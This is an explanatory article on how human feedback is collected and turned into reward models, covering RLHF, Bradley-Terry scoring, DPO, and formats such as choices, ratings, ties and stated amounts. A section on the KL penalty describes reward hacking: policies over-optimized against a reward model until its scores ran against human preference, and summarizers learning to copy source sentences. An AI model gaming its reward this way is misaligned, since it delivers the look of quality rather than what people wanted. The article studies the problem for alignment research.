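# Designing human feedback for reward models: label formats, choice of raters and consistency checks

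## How human judgments become a reward model

A reward model is an AI model that scores another AI model's answers. Developers train it on human judgments, most often records of which of two answers a person thought was better. They then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that the public eventually uses, to write answers that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

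Developers train reward models on human judgments because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. The people who judge the answers, called raters here and annotators or labelers in many papers, are slow and cost money, and a policy in training produces far more answers than any team could read. The reward model therefore scores those answers in place of the raters. Any errors in the raters' judgments also affect the scores, and the policy is trained on those scores repeatedly. Seemingly simple decisions therefore matter a good deal, including whether to ask raters for a choice, a number or a written reason, whom to hire, and how to detect conflicting labels.

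The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair, typically in three to five seconds. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots that learned from the task's true score. The team also used 900 choices, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no score.

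*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a small model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

### From prompt to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in a form that later papers still follow. The team used it to create InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions.

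1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This gave the team a starting model.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the team sampled several answers each. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one prompt yields different answers on different runs.
3. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt from best to worst.
4. The team trained a reward model on the rankings. It was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.
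5. The policy, which began as a copy of the starting model, wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

Ranking saves labor because one careful reading of a prompt produces many comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. These pairs are not independent evidence, since one person made them all in one sitting. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate, the reward model overfit after a single pass over the data, meaning that it memorized its examples and did worse on new ones. Keeping all pairs from one prompt together in training solved this.

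Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### From choices to scores

A rater supplies a choice, and the reward model has to supply a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

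P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the scores counts. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins.

Training uses the formula in the other direction, from choices to scores. For each comparison the reward model scores both answers, and the log loss is

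loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 choose A. If the reward model scores A higher than B by d, the average loss is −0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log σ(−d). It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.73, which means d = ln(73/27), or about 1.0. The average loss is 0.58 at that gap and 0.69 with no gap. It rises to 0.86 at a gap of 3, because the formula then gives too low a probability to B, which 27 raters chose.

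Real datasets seldom have 100 raters on one pair, and often there is only one label. The loss for a single label has no lowest point, because it keeps falling as the gap widens. The rest of the dataset does most to limit the gap, since the same reward model has to fit every other comparison. The fitted gap therefore reflects how predictably raters choose between answers of that sort, which is only loosely related to how much better one answer is.

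The fit also depends on what the developer assumes about raters. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Under that assumption, the same 73 votes out of 100 give a gap of about 1.13.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the scale. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. So if the scores come from comparisons alone, a 2 for an answer to one prompt and a 1 for an answer to another are not evidence that the first answer is better.

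### The KL penalty and reward hacking

In the last stage the policy earns the reward model's score minus a charge for moving away from its starting point:

reward = r(answer) − β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

Here π(answer) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π₀(answer) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times more likely, the logarithm of π(answer)/π₀(answer) is about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps the policy's answers similar to those in the reward model's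 training data, where the scores are more trustworthy.

The penalty weight β strongly affects the result. The best possible policy for this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/β), then rescales. In the example where 73 of 100 raters preferred A, suppose the starting model wrote A and B equally often. With β = 1, the best policy writes A 73 times for every 27 times it writes B, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the ratio becomes (73/27)^10, or about 21,000 to 1. The smaller β turns a moderate majority into near certainty, based on a score gap that was inferred from the raters' choices and that no rater stated.

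Stiennon and colleagues studied the effect of too weak a penalty. They trained policies against one reward model, with varying amounts of training, and had people compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people's approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

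Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without providing what developers wanted the score to measure. A simple case appears in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers wanted good summaries but had only asked raters to ensure accuracy. Sentences copied whole from the source are accurate, so the raters preferred them and the models learned to copy. The models matched the raters' preferences, so the problem was the question the raters had to answer.

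A reward model can fail even when its labels are faultless. In some tests, Christiano and colleagues used labels that a program computed from the game's real score. When they gathered all the labels at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early labels did not cover the kind of play the agent reached later. The team concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

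### Generative reward models and DPO

All the reward models above are scalar, meaning that they return a single number with no explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of the answer before giving its verdict, which may be a score or a choice of the better answer. Each judgment takes more computation, but developers can read the critique, and they can train on raters' written reasons as well as their choices. The verdict can still be wrong even if the critique is sensible.

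Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method of Rafailov and colleagues, and it does without a separate reward model. They took the exact form of the best policy and solved it for the score. The score of an answer then equals β log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one answer's score from another's, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

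loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

Training on this loss makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than under the starting model, without reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the older procedure on summaries and single-turn dialogue. One motive for DPO, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that a poorly trained reward model can greatly damage the policy. DPO removes the reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and uses the same labels, so it doesn't fix bad labels.

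### What one binary label leaves out

A typical row in a preference dataset holds a prompt, answers A and B, and a mark showing that the rater preferred A. This binary label doesn't record how strong the preference was, so a rater who thought B was dangerous and one who mildly disliked B's last sentence would give the same label.

A comparison label also doesn't record why the rater chose one response. Response A may have won because it was correct or because it was longer, and the reward model can only infer the reason from patterns across thousands of comparisons, so it may infer the wrong one. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model had learned some bias toward longer summaries. They had people make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it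 only 62.6% of the time.

The mark also doesn't record whose judgment it was. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and even the raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. They also split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. The drop is small, but OpenAI had picked its raters with a screening test, so the result is weak evidence about people outside that pool of raters.

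Finally, a single label cannot show whether the rater would make the same choice again, because a considered judgment and a random choice look identical. For example, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose at random or picked the worst answer on purpose.

### Project Lily and the place of human judgment in 2026

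Some current projects require raters to give much more than a score. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) uses internal documents to describe how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, without the username but sometimes with a summary of that user's past chatbot use. The contractor writes down what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT answers. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors steering ChatGPT away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and from presenting itself as human.

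This fills several of the gaps in a binary label. The rating can record strength, and the critique gives a reason. The written summary shows how the rater understood the request, which matters because Ouyang and colleagues had warned that a rater, who is not the user, may misread what the user wanted. If two contractors rate the same answer differently, their summaries would let a reviewer see whether they had understood the request differently or only disagreed about the answer.

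Much training now involves no human rater at the moment of scoring. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on code, and AI judges score many answers that can't be checked this way. Human judgments matter most where there is no answer key, as with tone, flattery, or whether a reply suits what the person meant. People also write the rubrics (lists of criteria to check one by one) that AI judges apply, and developers need human verdicts to find out whether an AI judge works well.

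The companies still buy this work on a large scale. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom have lost the job for letting AI do it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic also uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. A Guardian investigation, quoted in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), found thousands of people rating and moderating Google's AI output through one contracting firm. One worker had ten minutes for each task. These headcounts do not show how much of the training signal comes from people, and the companies' own labels are mostly private.

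Outside researchers therefore rely heavily on public datasets, and four of them supply much of the evidence on how to design feedback:

- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains choices between two chatbot answers, some made for helpfulness and some for harmlessness.
- HelpSteer2, from the chip company Nvidia in 2024, has ratings from 0 to 4 on five separate qualities of an answer, among them correctness and verbosity.
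- HelpSteer3, Nvidia's 2025 successor, adds graded preferences and written feedback, and covers code, science and several languages.
- PRISM, an academic project from 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to information about who those people are.

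## Choosing between two answers or rating them

A rater can judge two answers in several formats, and the format limits what a reward model can learn from the judgment. The simplest is a binary choice of A or B. In a graded choice, the rater also says how much better the winner is, or can declare a tie. With ratings, the rater scores each answer separately, for instance from 1 to 5. In the rarest format, the rater states the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

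Each format needs its own loss. In the table below, r is the reward model's score and d = r(A) − r(B).

| Format | Example label | Typical loss | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A is better | −log σ(d) | Raters must pick a winner between equally good answers, and a trivial difference counts as much as a grave one |
| Graded choice | A is slightly better | −Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d), with Z between 0 and 1 | Raters disagree about what "slightly" means, or choose a tie to avoid deciding |
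| Rating | A gets 4, B gets 3 | (r(A) − 4)² + (r(B) − 3)² | Raters use the scale differently and give many answers the same score |
| Amount of money | $5 to have A instead of B | (d − 5)² | Raters don't really pay, and some name larger sums than others for the same improvement |

### Forced choices and crowded scales

The usual argument for asking raters to choose between answers is that people who can't agree whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree that it is better than another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) supports this with experts' judgments of paintings. The experts judged the same works one at a time and in pairs, and they agreed with each other more when comparing pairs for at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and attribute judged. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for color, so comparison seems to help most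 where the criteria are vague.

When people rate answers, a strict rater and a lenient rater can give different scores to an answer they think is equally good. Squared-error loss trains the reward model to fit that difference as if it reflected the answer's quality. If the strict rater happens to see most of the coding answers, the model can learn that coding answers are worse. In a comparison, one person judges both answers, so strictness cancels out.

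Raters also cluster their scores at a few levels. Someone who can't decide may choose the midpoint, but scores can also cluster elsewhere. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used a scale from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the scores were above 4, with a large share at 7. When two answers get the same score, the ratings don't show which was better. Human ratings in that study implied a tie in 40.8% of pairs, while people who compared the same answers directly called a tie in 30.9%.

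Unlike ratings, choices put two answers side by side, which makes small differences stand out. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons made AI judges more sensitive to subtle and often unimportant features such as tone or style. A binary choice also can't record that both answers are bad.

### When ratings and choices conflict

Bansal and colleagues tested how often the two formats lead to the same verdict. Thirteen people compared 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, and thirteen others rated the same answers one by one. Four people labeled each item. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4. These choices matched the direct ones in only 40.6% of comparisons.

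That figure overstates how sharply the formats conflicted, because it counts ties as a separate verdict. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of comparisons. In another 45%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. Ordinary disagreement between people accounts for some of the remaining conflict. Under the comparison format, a fourth rater agreed with the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Conflicts were also more common when the two answers had similar ratings.

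However, some of the conflict between comparisons and ratings was systematic. In one example, the people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but the people rating them separately marked the dense answer down because they thought it didn't follow the instructions.

The format used for evaluation also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often the picks beat answers from a stronger OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points. A developer who tests only with comparisons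 may therefore conclude that comparisons are the best training data, partly because the test and the training share a format.

The systems in that study are now very old, but the conflict persists. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread inconsistency between direct scores and pairwise choices in every AI judge it tested, especially on hard items. Its human raters were often inconsistent too.

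### Both formats on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison. The Nvidia team had the HelpSteer2 raters, who scored each answer on helpfulness and other qualities, also compare the two answers to a prompt. They chose among seven options: "slightly better", "better" or "much better" for either answer, or "neither response is valid". The team left out a tie to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look harder for differences. Three to five people labeled almost every pair.

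Here the formats agreed well. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the choice. One likely reason is that the same people gave both labels in one sitting, whereas Bansal and colleagues used separate groups. The choices still added information, because raters leaned toward one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

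Raters could not choose a tie, but 22% of pairs still ended up as ties. The team averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result, which came to zero when the raters had disagreed. The team dropped these pairs, along with the 10% of tasks where even the three most similar labels were far apart. The 7,118 remaining pairs are therefore the clearer cases, and the experiments provide little evidence about pairs where the better answer is hard to pick.

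The team trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. For the choices it tried three losses, with m = 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the preference:

- The regular loss, −log σ(d), ignores strength.
- The margin loss, −log σ(d − m), pushes for a wider gap between the scores when the preference is stronger.
- The scaled loss, −m log σ(d), counts a "much better" pair three times, as if it appeared three times in the data.

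The scores below are percentages on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to pick the better of two answers.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Choices, regular loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then choices with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

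Ratings scored 0.3 points higher, too small a difference to show which format is better. Ignoring the strength of the choices lowered the score by 1.2 points, four times as much. Combining the formats helped, but only with the scaled loss. Starting from the same rating-trained model, the regular and margin losses reached 92.7 and 93.0, no better than ratings alone. The last row shows the result of moving the model's weights further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them.

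The advantage of the scaled loss hardly carried over to policies. When Wang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the same choices, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The margin of error was about three points.

Ratings and choices produce scores that developers can use in different ways. A model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 mostly gives scores in that range, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 2. The best model trained on choices between two answers gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and those scores are meaningful only when comparing answers to the same prompt.

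### Ratings and choices in control tasks

Researchers who train simulated robots can test feedback formats more easily, because each task has a true score against which to check the result. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduced R4, which learns from ratings without assuming that the steps of the scale are equal in size. At each training step, R4 takes one clip from every rating level and ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. To allow gradual training, R4 uses a smoothed version of ranking that changes continuously with the predictions.

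Across six simulated robot tasks with computer-generated labels, R4 learned faster than every other method tested in three and reached a higher final score in four. Three of the other methods learn from choices. Each method got the same number of labels, but human raters would have had to watch twice as many clips to supply the choices, because each choice covers two clips and each rating covers one.

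The team also ran a small study in which eight people each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks. Participants chose their own number of rating levels, from 4 to 12. R4 still beat an older rating method on both tasks, and participants put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study shows that rating clips is manageable, but not whether it is easier than comparing them, because no one in the study compared clips.

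In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten control environments: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that give a value to a cluster of similar situations, and comparisons between such clusters. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons, and the two types based on clusters generally did best. The team acknowledges that collecting cluster descriptions from real people would be difficult.

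When Metz and colleagues added errors to the labels, reward models trained on ratings or comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type in one running task, but did no better than the average single type in another. A reward model's correlation with the true score also poorly predicted how well the resulting agent performed. This is a reason for caution about small differences on tests like RewardBench, which measure the reward model and not the policy trained on it.

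### Ordinal feedback: labels between 0 and 1

Developers often collect the strength of a choice and then throw it away. Meta's Llama 3 team asked raters for four strengths of preference, merged the top two and discarded the other pairs, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Their alternative is to replace the 0 or 1 in the log loss with a label Z that can take values in between:

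loss = −Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d)

A label Z of 1 means that A is better, 0 that B is better and 0.5 that they are equal. "A is slightly better" might be 0.75. The loss is then lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, which is a reward gap d of about 1.1. A single graded label can therefore limit the gap, which a binary label can't do.

The method rests on one assumption, unbiasedness:

E[Z | prompt, A, B] = P(A over B)

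The label Z, averaged over raters, must equal the share of the population that prefers A. Z is then a rater's estimate of that share, and how strongly the rater prefers either answer shouldn't affect it. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

Finer labels help under this assumption because they are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so its average is 0.8 and its variance is 0.16. If raters can also use 0.5, they could choose 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), it can fall to 0.01.

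The loss is linear in Z, so its expected value depends only on the average label. Every format would therefore lead to the same reward model if data were unlimited, but with limited data, noisier labels make the model more likely to fit random errors in the labels. Liu and colleagues prove that unbiased ordinal labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. This complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on errors with new data.

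They tested the idea on two small language models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the number of levels made little difference. The smaller model's accuracy was 93.3% with binary labels and 93.7% with five levels. On RewardBench, which lies outside the training distribution, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. The larger model's rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five levels.

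These labels were simulated. A large reward model estimated the probability that A was better, and the researchers drew labels at random so that they were unbiased by construction. The experiment therefore shows what finer labels are worth if the assumption holds, but it doesn't test whether real raters satisfy it. Cautious raters would violate it. For example, if 95% of people prefer A but every rater marks it "slightly better", the average label is 0.75 and the fitted gap is 1.1 instead of about 2.9.

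### Learning what "slightly better" means

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid assigning a number to each label. They object that developers guess these numbers, whether they are margins, scaling factors or fixed probabilities such as 0.75. Their reward model learns its scores together with cutoffs on d, the gap between the two answers' scores. The probability that a rater's label lies above a cutoff t is σ(d − t).

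Suppose the cutoffs for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 2. The rater then calls A at least slightly better with probability 0.82, at least better with probability 0.62 and much better with probability 0.27. The probability of exactly "better" is 0.62 − 0.27, or 0.35. Training adjusts both the scores and the cutoffs to make the observed labels likely. If raters are generally reluctant to say "much better", training raises the top cutoff.

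The team trained three language models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested each on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric cutoffs had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. In the others, the margin, scaled or fixed-probability loss came first. The clearest win for symmetric cutoffs was with Llama on HelpSteer2, where they scored 84.3% on RewardBench against 80.2% for the margin loss, and made 282 errors against 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model.

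The errors were also much smaller, with the average gap in favor of the wrong answer falling from 3.8 to 0.5. Large errors are dangerous because a policy gets more reward for exploiting them. But part of that drop may come from a change in scale. Scores have no natural scale, and the new method penalizes large cutoffs, which tends to shrink all the gaps, including the correct ones.

Shifting every label by one level left the average RewardBench score between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on clean labels, because the cutoffs could move to compensate. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little damage. All raters share one set of cutoffs, though, so the method can correct for a habit the whole group shares but not distinguish a strict rater from a lenient one.

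### What to do with ties

Many teams drop ties because the ordinary log loss needs a winner. Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768, with Z = 0.5. A share between 25% and 75% raised accuracy on held-out pairs by roughly 0.5 to 2 percentage points. On RewardBench, 25% ties improved the larger model from 83.2% to 84.9% and left the smaller one level, while 50% ties made both slightly worse. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because they could then fit the training data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

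An older approach adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model itself. The probability that A wins becomes

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + λ exp(r(B))]

where λ is at least 1, and the probability that neither wins goes to a tie. With λ = 5, two answers with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that the plain model often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps, and that the version with ties brings those gaps close to zero. Liu and colleagues consider the extra parameter unnecessary, because a reward model has to score answers and doesn't need to predict how often people will call a tie.

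How much these choices matter probably depends on the task. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labeling them 0.5 in maze, sliding-tile and box-pushing puzzles, where a program supplied the labels, and found only small and inconsistent differences. A tie in a program's labels means that two options are exactly equal, which is rarely what people mean by a tie.

Ties between answers help show which comparisons human raters find close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs of chatbots that were nearly even, and ties became rarer as the gap between the chatbots widened. Dropping ties therefore makes people's opinions look more decisive than they were.

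A tie can also hide two real differences that cancel out. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, describes pairs in which one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. It replaces the tie with two training examples, one with each image as the winner, and reports smoother training as a result. For a reward model with a single score, though, the two examples give exactly the same loss as counting one tie with Z = 0.5 twice. The model can learn which image won on which quality only if it scores each quality separately.

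### One large fix or two small ones

All these labels describe one prompt at a time, but training a policy involves trade-offs between prompts. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style on two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall by 100 to 0.4.

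The gap between two answers' Bradley-Terry scores reflects only how predictably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice and a correctly spelled sentence to one with an obvious mistake, so both corrections raise the score by about the same amount.

Whitfill and Slocum formalize this by proving that no algorithm that receives only ordinal choices between answers can always find the most preferred model among those available. Their proof uses two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second, and two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' choices produce identical datasets, however much data is collected, so any algorithm must return the same model to both, and that model is the wrong one for one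 of them.

The theorem covers binary labels, but a similar argument applies to graded ones. A rater can label the medical fix "much better" and the style fixes "slightly better", but these labels don't show whether one large improvement is worth three small ones or three hundred. The developer needs cardinal feedback, meaning numbers whose sizes can be compared across prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum get such numbers by asking raters for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would spend to receive the better answer instead of the worse one. The loss is (d − w)², where d is the gap between the two answers' scores and w is the amount the rater states, so the gap should equal that amount. They prove that with complete and accurate data, a policy trained on these scores will be the one the developer most prefers.

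Five raters supplied more than 25,000 judgments on pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable pattern that choices miss. Because only the first model was trained to predict amounts, its lower error doesn't show that the resulting policy is better.

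Three further experiments addressed the policy. All of them compared ordinary DPO with a version that fits the amounts.

1. Raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the amounts were right in 91.7% of those.
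2. With simulated preferences, training on amounts led to a 50% higher average reward. The simulated amounts were exact, however, which no human rater's would be.
3. With the real data and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the method based on amounts won 5.9% of its Arena-Hard comparisons against GPT-4, while ordinary DPO won 3.8%.

The Arena-Hard result is weak evidence because both win rates are very low and the paper gives no error bars for them. On held-out pairs from the same experiment, the two methods favored the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%, close to chance. Weighting each pair by the stated amount raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style alone, ordinary DPO did better, at 66.7% to 55.6%. That fits the theory, since a method that gives more weight to large improvements gives less to small ones. The results also depend heavily on β, the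 weight that keeps the policy near its starting point. At β = 0.01 the unweighted figures were 65% for amounts and 50% for choices, and at β = 0.25 both methods fell to 34%.

### Stated amounts and one developer's preferences

The raters in this study stated amounts but never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics suggesting that stated and real payments do not differ much, but that research mostly concerns goods that people can buy, and few people have ever paid to have a single paragraph improved. It would be harmless if raters exaggerated every amount by the same proportion, because only the relative sizes matter. But if they exaggerate more for alarming errors than for dull ones, the reward model will learn the same bias.

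The amounts were also noisy. Each training pair had only one rater, so there was no second rating to check an odd figure against, and in a separate check the raters agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. The dataset also mixes answers to two questions, since some raters gave amounts of money and others gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

More fundamentally, the theorem assumes a single preference, which the paper takes to be the developer's. The paper sets aside the problem of combining many people's views. The raters were undergraduates and freelancers earning about $15 an hour, and their amounts serve the developer's purpose only if the raters know, or happen to share, the developer's sense of what matters.

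The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to make raters comparable. This makes sense if the raters are all estimating the same developer's values in different units. If they are expressing their own values, it removes real differences, because someone with a great deal at stake ends up with the same spread of amounts as someone who hardly cares. Leaving the amounts unscaled would also be unfair, since richer people can offer more money for the same benefit.

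*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the case of many users with different preferences. Suppose 60 users slightly prefer one style of answer, which gives each of them 1 unit of benefit, and 40 strongly prefer another, which gives each of them 10. The first style wins the vote even though it provides 60 units in total and the second would provide 400. The paper measures such losses by distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the trained policy's average benefit.

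Its analysis is somewhat more favorable to choices than Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. It assumes that each user chooses with some randomness, and more consistently when the difference matters more to them. How often users choose each answer then gives some information about how strong their preferences are, and the worst-case losses are much smaller than when every choice is certain. The assumption fits less well for the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, because people choose consistently in both cases.

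## Detailed feedback: separate qualities, marked passages and written critiques

Even a stated amount of money doesn't show why a rater prefers an answer, so the reward model still has to infer the reasons. More detailed feedback leaves less to infer. A rater can score several qualities separately, mark the good and bad passages, rewrite the answer, or explain the judgment in writing.

### Scores for separate qualities

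The HelpSteer2 raters scored each answer on five qualities. A policy in training needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine such scores, most simply as a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ...

Here s₁ is the score for one quality and w₁ is its weight. Suppose answer A gets 4 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and answer B gets the reverse. Equal weights produce a tie. With a weight of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for warmth, A scores 3.7 and B scores 1.3. Those weights suit a question about drug doses, but not a message to a grieving friend. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that the relevant qualities and their weights depend on the prompt and the answers. They say that fixing them in advance suits tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, but not open conversation or role-play.

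*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether separate scores train a better reward model than one overall score. The study used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The others first predicted up to twelve qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the actions in the prompt, and then combined these predictions in a weighted sum.

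The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, and its labels cost less. But when people compared images that the two kinds of model had picked, they preferred the direct model's choice only slightly more often, 25.6% of the time versus 24.9% for the two-stage model's. They were unsure in the remaining 49.5%.

To find out why the extra detail didn't help, Collins and colleagues replaced people's ratings with a rule that classified images as good or bad based on their photorealism, visual appeal and chaos. A two-stage model with scores for exactly those three qualities beat the direct model. Adding scores for five irrelevant qualities hardly helped, and a model with only those five scores did much worse.

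A two-stage model discards anything people care about that isn't on its list of qualities, whereas a direct model can still learn it from the image. Errors in the predicted qualities also carry over into the total score. A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "brightness matters only if the image isn't distorted".

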